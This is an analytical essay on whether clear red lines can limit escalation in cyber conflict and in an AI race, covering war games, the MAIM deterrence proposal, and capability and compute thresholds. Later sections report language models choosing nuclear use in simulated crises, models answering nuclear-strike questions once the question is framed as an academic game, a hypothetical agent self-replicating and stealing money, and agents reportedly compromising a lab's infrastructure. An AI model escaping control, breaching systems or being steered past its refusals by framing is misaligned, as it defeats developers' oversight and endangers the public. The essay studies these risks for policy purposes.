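Cyberattacks, in which a state breaks into computer networks to disrupt or damage what they control, are a better test of a missing line. Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, explain why such attacks have few clear thresholds. States usually hide their cyber weapons, because revealing one lets the target fix the flaw it exploits. A government may not quickly learn who attacked it. If it finds an intruder in its networks, it may be unable to tell whether the purpose is spying or sabotage. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) describes how this could start a war if a state mistakes a rival's spying for preparation to attack and strikes first.

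People do see a line around cyber conflict as a whole. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider examined this in a 2019 article on escalation firebreaks between cyber, conventional and nuclear attack. Schneider's slides, which the research company NSI published in 2018, appear to describe the article's experiment. Each American participant read one of nine accounts of an attack on a US power plant. The accounts varied both the means of attack (cyber, conventional or nuclear) and the damage (economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout), so the experiment can separate the effect of the weapon from the effect of the damage.

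*Responding to Uncertainty* summarises the finding that the public is less willing to retaliate against a cyber operation than against a physical attack with the same effects. Nobody is sure why, since people react psychologically to cyber and conventional terrorism in similar ways. Kreps and Schneider pointed out that if the United States threatened to answer cyberattacks with nuclear weapons, it would have to overcome the public's evident reluctance before anyone believed the threat.

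There seems to be no comparable break within the cyber category. The World's *Ladder Theory Part II* (2022) describes a survey by Leal and Musgrave that found "no bright line" between severe and less severe cyberattacks. Support for harsher retaliation rose smoothly as people judged the attack to be worse. So "no physical attacks" does fairly well on the tests for a clear line, but "no serious cyberattacks" does badly because nobody can say where "serious" begins.

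### How American officials played cyber conflict

In war games, American officials did nearly the opposite of climbing steadily from small cyberattacks to large ones and then to bombs. We would expect that steady climb if the lack of a line inside cyber conflict made escalation easy. Schneider's *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* reviews six large games that the US Naval War College held between 2011 and 2016. Each had 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders as players, who could use any instrument of national power. The enemy and the intensity of the crisis changed from game to game.

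In five of the six games, the players launched cyberattacks only after conventional weapons had caused destruction. They put forces on nuclear alert more readily than they attacked a computer network. They repeatedly said they feared escalation, and some worried that a cyberattack could "lead to nuclear war".

The players were just as slow to answer cyberattacks. The enemy launched large ones in these games, some with effects in allied countries as bad as those of nuclear weapons. The American team didn't respond to the cyberattacks in any of the six games. Doubt about the culprit can't explain this, because the organisers told the players who was responsible. "This is cyber," one player explained, "it's different psychologically."

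These two kinds of restraint are hard to reconcile, because players who thought their own cyberattack might start a nuclear war did little about the enemy's. Schneider suggests several explanations without settling on one. The first is that the United States had enough conventional and economic strength to hold back its cyber weapons and absorb the enemy's attacks. Officials may also have extended the nuclear taboo to cyber weapons, partly because US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, had been responsible for cyber weapons too. Or an attack on a network may not provoke the gut reaction that an explosion does.

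None of these explanations requires a line that both sides recognise. The enemy in these games was already attacking on a large scale, and the American team held back anyway. This was restraint by one side, not tacit bargaining, and it could end whenever that side changed its mind or its leader. In one of the six games, the Americans launched their own cyberattacks, although they still did not respond to the enemy's. The player leading the American team chose a strategy of "escalate to dominate", attacked domestic and military targets through their networks early on, and followed with a large conventional offensive.

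### The International Crisis Wargame

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested a more dangerous kind of cyberattack with a wider range of players. Their International Crisis Wargame had 580 players in 115 teams, at places including the Naval War College, Stanford, Norway, Argentina and Thailand. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and seized the region. In the second, it invaded and readied its nuclear forces.

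The designers varied whether a team had an "exploit" and whether it learned that the enemy had one to use against it. An exploit was a cyber weapon that would probably cut off the other side's ability to launch nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Some teams faced one of these conditions, some faced both, and some faced neither. Each team then wrote a plan for each scenario, choosing from sixteen possible actions, and nobody played the enemy.

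Nuclear use remained a clear line even under invasion. No team launched a nuclear attack in the first scenario. In the second, 85% of teams ordered air attacks and 81% put their nuclear forces on alert, but only 9% used nuclear weapons. One team wrote that firing them was "a Rubicon we did not want to cross first". On another team, a player who pushed for nuclear use reported that the others had "overruled and impeached" the head of government.

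No team that lacked the exploit used nuclear weapons, although many strategists had expected that a government afraid of losing control of its nuclear weapons would fire them while it still could. Among teams with only the vulnerability, 60% of players in the first scenario and 48% in the second said that it made them more restrained about nuclear use, in some cases because they doubted that their weapons would work. But fear of losing control also led some teams to plan to give lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch, or to automate retaliation, and both make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

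The teams with the exploit were bolder. In the second scenario, 21% of teams with the exploit but not the vulnerability used nuclear weapons, as did 11% of teams with both. These attacks came from about ten teams in total, so the difference between the two groups may not mean much. Use of the exploit itself is better evidence of boldness. In that scenario, 82% of teams with only the exploit used it, as did 92% of those with both. The exploit was so attractive that over 30% of the teams that had no such weapon included one in their plans anyway.

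Players often described the exploit as the less escalatory option, because it was covert and they might be able to deny it. But 43 teams explicitly planned to disable the enemy's nuclear forces in the second scenario. Of these, 39 relied on a cyberattack against the enemy's nuclear command, and 19 of those combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes. An enemy that suddenly lost contact with its missiles, and then saw aircraft heading for them, would have good reason to think that a disarming strike had begun. Players recognised a line at firing nuclear weapons but not at disabling the enemy's, although that might be nearly as dangerous.

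This is the best evidence in the cyber games that a missing line can make people take risks they would otherwise avoid, but it is not evidence of escalation drift. The designers told the teams that the second scenario did not depend on what they had done in the first, and the more violent plans followed an invasion that the designers had scripted. A game with two separate decisions can't show whether players would have reached the same point through many small steps. Schneider and colleagues also made the exploit far more effective than a real one would probably be, so that if even this exploit had no effect, they could rule out a large role for cyber weapons.

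Players in the two sets of games also used cyberattacks at different stages. The American officials used them after the bombing had started. In the International Crisis Wargame, 40% of games included cyberattacks on military targets in the first scenario, when most teams were still relying on diplomacy and sanctions. The comparison is rough because the players and scenarios differed. But if one government sees a cyberattack as a step before war and another sees it as part of war, they have no focal point, and each could misread the other even while trying to be careful.

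### Could players have drawn a line?

Booth and Reddie designed a game called Tantalus to see whether threats could stop a cyberattack. Each player chose an action, then received any threats the other players had made. Players could change their action if a threat concerned it. This lets researchers observe successful deterrence, which in real life looks the same as nobody having planned an attack. Across 394 games with 1,090 players, threats stopped planned cyberattacks about as often as planned conventional ones.

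Players made threats far less often when they faced a possible cyberattack than when they faced a physical one. Booth and Reddie think the players had resigned themselves to intrusions. Cyber conflict may therefore lack some red lines because governments have not bothered to announce them. But a red line would be harder to enforce outside the game, because a victim may take months to discover an attack and may be unable to prove who carried it out.

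Most research outside these games also suggests that cyberattacks rarely lead to escalation. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* notes that studies using historical data, surveys and simulations find little correlation between the two. Erica Lonergan, writing for the Atlantic Council, says experts have recently moved away from assuming that cyberattacks are dangerously escalatory. In Marks's (2019) column *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought*, Schneider says the emerging view is that cyberattacks "aren't unusually escalatory".

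That record comes mostly from calmer times. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* points out that two nuclear-armed peers have never used cyber operations against each other in a militarised crisis. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), Jason Healey and Robert Jervis argue that the same kind of operation can release pressure when relations are fairly stable but make war more likely when they are not. In an interview for Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), Schneider was wary of filling gaps in the evidence with analogies such as a cyber Pearl Harbor, which draw attention to the worst cases or to unlikely ones.

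Players without a clear line in cyber conflict generally held back, because they feared escalation, doubted their own systems, could absorb the damage or did not feel attacked. The important exception was when a cyber weapon seemed to offer a decisive advantage.

### Language models as players

Researchers have recently begun to replace the human players with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options, described in words, that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a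 model's choice with a more violent one to represent an accident.

In every game, at least one side made nuclear threats or put its forces on alert. Claude used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. At least one side used them in 95% of games. All-out nuclear war was rare. Models reached it three times, and only Gemini did so by choice. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen something slightly less extreme, and the accident rule escalated its choice to all-out war.

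Payne found that all three models treated the step from conventional to nuclear weapons as different in kind, but still took it. They were much more reluctant to cross the higher line between limited nuclear use and total war. Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, and no model chose any of them during the tournament, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may account for some of the difference. The pattern still resembles the Cold War games, in which Americans crossed the nuclear threshold when the alternative was defeat.

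Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to using such results to learn about war. They call it a "category error" to treat these simulations as war games, because war games are used to study human judgment and language models provide data only on language models. They also think the models' aggression is unsurprising, because the models learned from a strategic literature that covers threats and resolve much more than backing down, and from official statements that exaggerate governments' willingness to use nuclear weapons. Strategists have written little on how to tolerate defeat when the alternative is nuclear war, which may be why the models never made a concession.

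Panda and Reddie are right about what the games can show, and Payne largely agrees, since he presents the work as a study of "machine psychology". The results matter if governments come to rely on such models for advice in a crisis, but even then the wording of the question may matter as much as the model. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but that all nine models it tested will make that decision when it is presented as a move in an academic game. Payne's games are therefore poor evidence about whether human leaders would respect a line, and only a rough guide to what a model would recommend in a real crisis.

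### What carries over to an AI crisis

In an AI crisis, states would probably do much of what they did through cyber operations, such as stealing a model or disrupting a data centre. The cyber evidence applies fairly directly to these acts. It suggests that the public would be slower to demand retaliation than after a bombing, and that the victim might choose not to retaliate. It also suggests that an attacker would be tempted to carry out sabotage through a network, because this seems deniable and less likely to escalate the crisis, and might not notice when it had done something its rival considered intolerable.

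The restraint of the players who suffered cyberattacks is less likely to carry over to AI crises. The Hoover Institution's *How Dangerous Are Cyberattacks?* (2020) describes cyberattacks as often "covert, temporary, and intangible", and they have seldom threatened a lasting shift in power. A government that ignores one can usually repair its networks and be about as strong a year later, but if it let a rival take a commanding lead in AI, it might believe that it would never catch up. Schneider suggested that American officials absorbed cyberattacks partly because their country was so much stronger than its enemies, and a rival's lead in AI could threaten that strength.

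Restraint in the games may weaken when players see an advantage that might not last. The teams with the exploit knew it might stop working, and they planned bolder campaigns than the other teams. In Payne's games about a rising and a declining power, the models always argued for acting before the balance shifted, but their instructions had told them that the opportunity might not come again. Neither case closely resembles a human government deciding whether to accept a rival's permanent superiority, and nobody designed the cyber games to test that decision.

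## Could a capability milestone serve as a line?

The best-known proposal about that decision, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), assumes that no great power would accept a rival's permanent superiority. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will sabotage any rival AI project that threatens to produce such superiority, and that the prospect of sabotage will deter states from seeking it. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A government that wants to avoid such an attack has to know what would provoke it. The proposal's main answer is a capability milestone, the point at which AI systems take over AI research entirely.

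### How MAIM would work

The argument concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone possessed it could speed up all its later military research. It might learn to find every enemy submarine, or build missile defences good enough to make a rival's nuclear deterrent ineffective. Hendrycks and colleagues call this advantage a strategic monopoly. They think a rival would feel threatened whether or not the makers kept control of the system, because losing control would endanger everyone and keeping it would give the makers power over everyone else.

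The rival therefore has a motive to act early, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it also has the means. The most advanced AI projects need huge data centres, which are easy to find and very expensive to bury. Hackers or insiders can sabotage a model's training, and a missile can destroy the data centre. On this view, the great powers are already in this situation, which requires no treaty, only that governments recognise it.

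Nuclear retaliation follows an attack, but sabotage under MAIM has to come before the harm, so it depends on one government's judgement of how far another's research has progressed. A state can expect to lose its project "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". It is hard for that state to predict what its rivals will believe, and a shared line would make it easier.

The proposed milestone is an "intelligence recursion", Hendrycks and colleagues' term for AI research that is fully autonomous, rather than done by people with AI assistance as it is today. They ask readers to imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, with 10,000 copies working around the clock. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. In a later post on X, Hendrycks gave "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated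 AI research" as an example of a red line. He expected a recursion to take months and to be "discernible and disruptable through sabotage".

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect states to respect a capability line voluntarily. They reject a moratorium that starts when tests find a hazardous ability such as hacking. Armed forces want exactly those abilities, they argue, so each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would continue too. They also list defining escalation thresholds among AI's "wicked problems", which are open-ended and have no clear test of success. Recursion is therefore a red line that relies on a threat. It would become a clear line only if both governments understood it the same way.

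### Three conditions for a red line

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to prevent the development of smarter-than-human AI, doubts that a capability milestone could serve as a red line. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the red line. The unwanted act must be impossible without crossing the line, and the state making the threat must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly.

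The last two conditions resemble Schelling's requirement that both sides can recognise a limit. The first adds to that requirement, because a line can be clear and still be in the wrong place. For example, an army can stop at a river that everyone can see and still shell the town on the far bank.

A state could get much of the advantage that its rivals fear from a recursion without crossing a line drawn at fully autonomous research. Suppose AI takes over nine-tenths of a laboratory's research, measured by the hours people used to spend on it, and does that part almost instantly, while people do the remaining tenth at their old pace. The whole job now takes about a tenth as long, even though the research is not fully autonomous. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same tenfold speed-up to illustrate a recursion. The real gain would be smaller, because experiments also need computing power and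 AI researchers do not create more of it just by working faster, but that shortage would slow a full recursion too.

MIRI also objects that waiting until automated researchers are at work is "as late in the game as one could possibly react". An acceptable use of these systems, such as writing software, is only a short step from a dangerous one, such as designing a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. A rival would have to notice the change and respond almost at once.

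MIRI gives several reasons why it is difficult to draw the line earlier, at the abilities that would make a recursion possible. Each new model speeds up its developers' work by only a little more, so a state can use salami tactics, making improvements that each seem too small to justify an attack. A company that tries to build a better programming assistant will also probably build a model that is better at AI research, so a line around the dangerous ability would prohibit the ordinary products that MAIM is supposed to leave alone.

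Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, even in a narrow field such as finding flaws in software. A government might therefore promise in good faith to stay below a line and then find that a company on its territory had crossed it. A model that tests below the line may also cross it months later, because developers can improve it after its main training by training it further or connecting it to software that lets it work through long tasks alone.

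A foreign government would have to follow all this from outside. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI points out that this is circular, because a state that threatens sabotage if a rival crosses a line would need the inspections to tell whether the rival had crossed it.

### An early-warning threshold at Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic and an outside evaluator, METR, had to decide whether AI had passed a capability threshold in practice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has set itself an early-warning threshold for the automation of AI research. METR is a California nonprofit that tests advanced AI.

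In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same report. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

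METR had far better access than a foreign government could openly expect. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks on the question, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on released and unreleased models. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the tests, and it fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the removed evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

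A spy agency might obtain some of the same documents. Hendrycks and colleagues think one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. But METR had many of the documents and still couldn't settle the question. A rival state would have to interpret them without help from the people who wrote them, and would have more reason to suspect a trick. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) notes that a state close to superintelligence would want to spread false information that made it look less advanced, to avoid sabotage.

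The same article describes how officials could err in either direction. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and wrongly conclude that it was racing for dominance, or they might miss a new design that let a Chinese laboratory leap ahead. If each government thinks it could lose its independence by missing a rival's advance, it will tend to attack on weak evidence.

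The Anthropic case is in one respect a harder test than Hendrycks's line would face. The evaluators were trying to distinguish 1.9 from 2, while a laboratory with thousands of AI researchers and no human ones might look very different from today's laboratories. But a government has to recognise the line when it is close, and it is then harder to tell apart from the present.

### Mazarr's objection

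Michael Mazarr, a RAND political scientist whose work on deterrence helped MIRI build its checklist, thinks MAIM describes a world that is unlikely to exist. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he repeats an argument he made earlier with two colleagues, that states will struggle to justify a war over AI progress partly because "there's no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack". He expects superintelligence to come from "a thousand incremental steps" and to arrive sooner in some fields than in others. He also expects many of its discoveries to take years to turn into military or economic strength.

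Mazarr finds this reassuring, because a government that never reaches a moment of decisive danger has no strong reason to attack on any particular day. But he and his colleagues also warned that the lack of a threshold could make MAIM a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's research in near paranoia. The two claims are compatible, because a gradual path gives governments no reason to start planning a preventive attack if neither plans one already. If both have announced that they will attack at some critical point, and neither knows where it is, either might take any alarming news as a sign that the point has been reached.

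He adds that his conclusion could change "if a single, profound threshold emerged" and one side had to face the possibility of strategic defeat. Governments can use the nuclear threshold to judge where to stop. A state developing AI would be able to use a capability milestone the same way, but its rival would also be able to use it to decide when to strike, or to strike just beforehand if the milestone was the last chance. A clearer milestone could therefore help a state that was willing to stop, but make war more likely if the state was unwilling.

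Mazarr's forecast of a slow transition is less certain than his point about thresholds. Progress can be smooth and still very fast. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research work in February 2026 and 26% in August, for example, according to the company's own index. Outsiders also see progress in jumps, because companies choose when to reveal it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a large collection of mathematical results from an unreleased model. A foreign ministry reading the news that day might well have thought that AI had suddenly advanced.

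### The case for a vague line

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety replied to their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They insist that recursion is a useful red line. They argue that if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation of AI by themselves, other states would clearly be justified in disrupting the work. They agree with their critics that some milestones are useless, and think the term "AGI" means too little for a threat tied to it to influence anyone.

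Hendrycks and Khoja also address the objection that a recursion might finish too soon for a rival to respond. David Abecassis, one of the critics, had suggested it could take days or weeks. They answer that most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would leave a rival plenty of time. If recursion still proved too late a line, the inspections that MAIM encourages could help states commit to earlier ones.

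Hendrycks and Khoja argue more broadly that deterrence doesn't need precise lines set in advance. Deterrence shapes how someone sees the risks of an action, and a state can do that through precise red lines, deliberate ambiguity or constant communication. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly where that threshold is, yet no state has brought down the American power grid. Law also relies on vague standards such as "reasonable" behaviour. Tax law avoids them, and Hendrycks and Khoja think this makes it unusually fragile.

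States could start with an ambiguous line and clarify it through talks about particular developments. If the talks failed, a government would learn from early acts of sabotage that it had gone too far. A government that ignored these warnings and fortified its data centres would reveal its intentions, and its rivals could then justify stronger measures. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous. In their view, the critics are blaming MAIM for problems it is meant to manage.

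A vague threat can deter, because governments often stay well away from an action when they don't know where punishment begins. But this works best when staying away requires little change. A government can leave the American power grid alone without changing its daily operations. Staying well away from automated AI research would mean giving up better programming tools, which companies in both countries build and use for commercial reasons. Each new model moves these companies further into the range where punishment might begin, whether or not their governments want a recursion.

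The power grid is also weak evidence that ambiguity deters. A blackout is a distinct event, even if the punishment for it is unclear, and a government would have little reason to cause one in peacetime. The absence of such blackouts may be no better evidence about deterrence than the quiet games in Pauly's sample are about the nuclear threshold.

People can live with the word "reasonable" in law because a court will decide what it means, explain its decision and expect both sides to obey. They can also use earlier rulings to predict what a court will decide. Two rival governments would have no such court to define "destabilising AI project". Each would interpret the term for itself, and every case that might clarify it would be an act of sabotage.

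Using sabotage as a warning conflicts with another part of the MAIM proposal. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends covert cyberattacks on training partly because training runs are unpredictable even when nothing is wrong, which hides the sabotage. If a model turns out badly, its engineers may blame a software bug, and their government can't learn where its rival's line is from an attack nobody has noticed. The government would notice an open attack, but the players in Proud Prophet explained their strikes over a hotline and still failed to convince each other.

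The months that Hendrycks and Khoja allow for a response also begin when the recursion does. A rival would spend some of that time finding out that the recursion had started, and more of it deciding whether the evidence was good enough to act on. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply shows that MAIM could frighten a government without a precise line, but not that the government would know where to stop.

### Where would two governments draw the line?

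Published figures on automated research make it possible to try the exercise. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, succeed at the work its researchers give them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports the main results. In March, agents working without human help completed 23% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and by October they completed 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

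Suppose the American and Chinese governments, without consulting each other, each choose a point on these curves beyond which they would not tolerate automated research. Both might prefer round numbers. The table shows when OpenAI would reach four such points if the trend from March to October continued in a straight line. That assumption is crude, but good enough to show how far apart the points are.

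| Line | Approximate date |
|---|---|
| 50% of two-to-four-hour tasks | Late 2026 |
| 50% of four-to-eight-hour tasks | Early 2027 |
| 90% of two-to-four-hour tasks | Late 2027 |
| 90% of four-to-eight-hour tasks | Spring 2028 |

The earliest and latest dates are about 16 months apart. If one government chose the earliest line and its rival chose the latest, the first government would believe for more than a year that its rival had crossed the line, while the rival believed it was still showing restraint.

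The choice of task matters as much as the percentage. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for running finished models. From the same results, one government could conclude that recursive self-improvement was approaching, while another could conclude that the agents were tools that still needed close supervision.

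The numbers may not measure the same thing from month to month. OpenAI's researchers changed which tasks they gave to agents, so part of the improvement may come from better choices about what to delegate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

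Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses a different yardstick, an index that estimates the share of the company's AI research and development done by AI. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, explains that the index uses a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human intervention). At AL4, the AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. By August, Claude led 26% of the work, and more than 90% was at least a collaboration between people and AI. None of the measured work was fully autonomous.

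The article appeared in China on the day Anthropic published the index, so both governments could see the same number and know that the other had seen it. That is an advantage, but the ratings come partly from Claude, and a suspicious government would have no independent way to check them.

In Schelling's prize game, people win only if they all write down the same limit. A player who wrote "50%" would have to hope the others meant the same tasks, the same task length and the same company's method. Schelling's players had the same problem with the roads on the map.

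Only the two ends of the scale avoid this problem. "No AI in AI research" and "no people in AI research" are both as simple as "no nuclear weapons", but developers passed the first long ago. Hendrycks proposed the second, which a player who thought carefully about the game would probably write. Of the points on the curve, it is the one that two governments are most likely to choose independently.

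They would still have to agree on when someone had crossed it, and the last step to full autonomy may be almost invisible. OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* post (September 2026) states that people still set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to continue training a model. If AI took over these decisions too, and a manager approved its plans each morning, the company could truthfully deny that its research was fully autonomous. A rival would need to know whether the manager ever rejected a plan, and satellite photographs can't show that.

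Hendrycks's phrase "thousands of AIs" does not help much, because the number of agents is also rising gradually. Before June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked fewer total hours than its people did. By mid-August they worked 3.1 days for every human working day. The point at which agents began to work more hours than people would have made an unusually clear line, but OpenAI reported it in September, after it had passed, as one statistic among many.

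### Events instead of levels

A line could be an event that either happens or doesn't, rather than a point on a curve. A model copying itself outside its developer's control might be such an event. In their discussion of loss of control, Hendrycks and colleagues describe a scenario in which somebody tells a capable AI agent to "survive and spread", and it installs copies of itself in scattered data centres and steals money to pay for them.

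This event does fairly well on Schelling's first test, discreteness. A working copy is either running beyond the developer's control or it isn't, though people could argue about a copy that survived for an hour or one that an employee helped escape.

AI escaping control is a less clearly unique line, because several similar events could equally count as the line. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service used for training. One government might regard such a breach as the moment when AI had escaped control. Another might wait until a copy of the AI was running on somebody else's computers, or until the AI had done serious damage. Mazarr expects a long chain of dangerous incidents as AI advances, some caused by models acting on their own. Each additional incident will make it harder to say which one was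 the line.

Recognizing that a model has escaped is harder still. The developer would usually be the first to know, and under MAIM it would have good reason to keep quiet, since admitting the escape could invite an attack. An outside government that found a copy might not be able to tell whether the model had escaped or been stolen. States also have no tradition of treating such an escape as a limit.

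More importantly, no government would have decided to cross the line. When a commander orders an army across a river, the enemy learns something about the commander's intentions, but a model's escape shows its developer's rivals only that the developer made a mistake. Self-copying might therefore work better as a shared alarm than as a limit in a contest between states. Both governments would have reason to fear the escaped model, and the useful response might be to help contain it.

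The line could also be the point at which a model reaches a named dangerous ability. The appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* lists three "critical capabilities": highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. But the same work reports that some AI systems could already beat experts on many virology tests, so by that measure AI had crossed one of the three lines before anyone proposed it.

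Companies can act on capability thresholds that they set and measure themselves. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have "critical" cyber capabilities under the company's own safety rules, and it confined work on the model to more secure systems. The following week, the computing power devoted to models of that class fell by 59%, although other models took up most of the freed capacity. OpenAI could act on preliminary evidence because a mistake would only have delayed its own work, whereas a government that bombed another country's data centre on the same evidence might start a war.

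An announcement may be the easiest event for both sides to recognise, because it has a date and every government can read it on the same day. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. However, the developer decides how to define the milestone and when to announce it, and could stay silent if it expected an announcement to lead to sabotage.

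## Could the size of a training run serve as a line?

A government that can't tell what a rival's AI can do may still be able to count the chips that train it. Some critics of capability milestones would therefore limit the inputs to AI instead. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* grants that a limit on dangerous abilities would be ideal. But developers learn what a model can do only after training it, and by then it may be too late to contain it. Before a training run starts, they can work out how much computing it needs, so a government can set a limit in advance and a company is unlikely to cross it by accident.

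Computing on this scale is also hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI chips are expensive and specialised, and that the most advanced projects need thousands of them. In its critique of MAIM, MIRI suggested moving the red line back from automated research to the manufacture of advanced chips, or to their concentration in data centres. Either would be easier for rivals to monitor than research. But deterrence would then block advanced AI altogether, and people would wait longer for some of its benefits.

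### How to count a training run

The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of the kind that computers use for numbers with decimals. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A standard rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

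The model performs about two operations per parameter to process each token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Under the rule, training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. If engineers then find a way to reach the same ability with half the computing, the next run needs only 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and an equally capable model falls under the line.

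A foreign government would have to estimate a training run's total computation from outside, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. MIRI calculates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies about 10¹⁵ operations a second for each chip. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would pass the EU threshold in just under twelve days. But that rate is about half an H100's top speed, and the share of top speed that chips reach varies between runs. If the chips averaged 35%, twelve days would produce about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. An intelligence agency that knew the exact number of chips and the length of the run could therefore still be unsure whether its rival had crossed the line.

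This disagreement is much narrower than one about whether a laboratory's research is fully autonomous. The two sides would differ by a factor of less than two, and an inspector with access to the chips could settle it. If the run was ten times over the limit, both sides would agree that it had crossed the line.

### What happens when a developer crosses a threshold

Lawmakers like training compute because it is "easy to count and hard to fake", according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026). The table shows the main thresholds that governments have adopted or others have proposed to them.

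| Measure | Threshold (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Reports to the federal government on training and safety tests |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force | A presumption that the model poses "systemic risk", and notice to the authorities within two weeks |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force | Public disclosures, and reports of serious incidents within 15 days |
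| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar disclosures, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Draft US federal bill | 10²⁵ | In circulation in Congress | Safety rules for frontier models |
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10²² and 10²⁴ | A proposal | Approval and monitoring above the lower figure, prohibition above the higher one |

None of the laws in force stops a training run because of its size. Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer that passes 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when it releases the model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. *Trust but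 Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's purpose as producing evidence to guide later policy.

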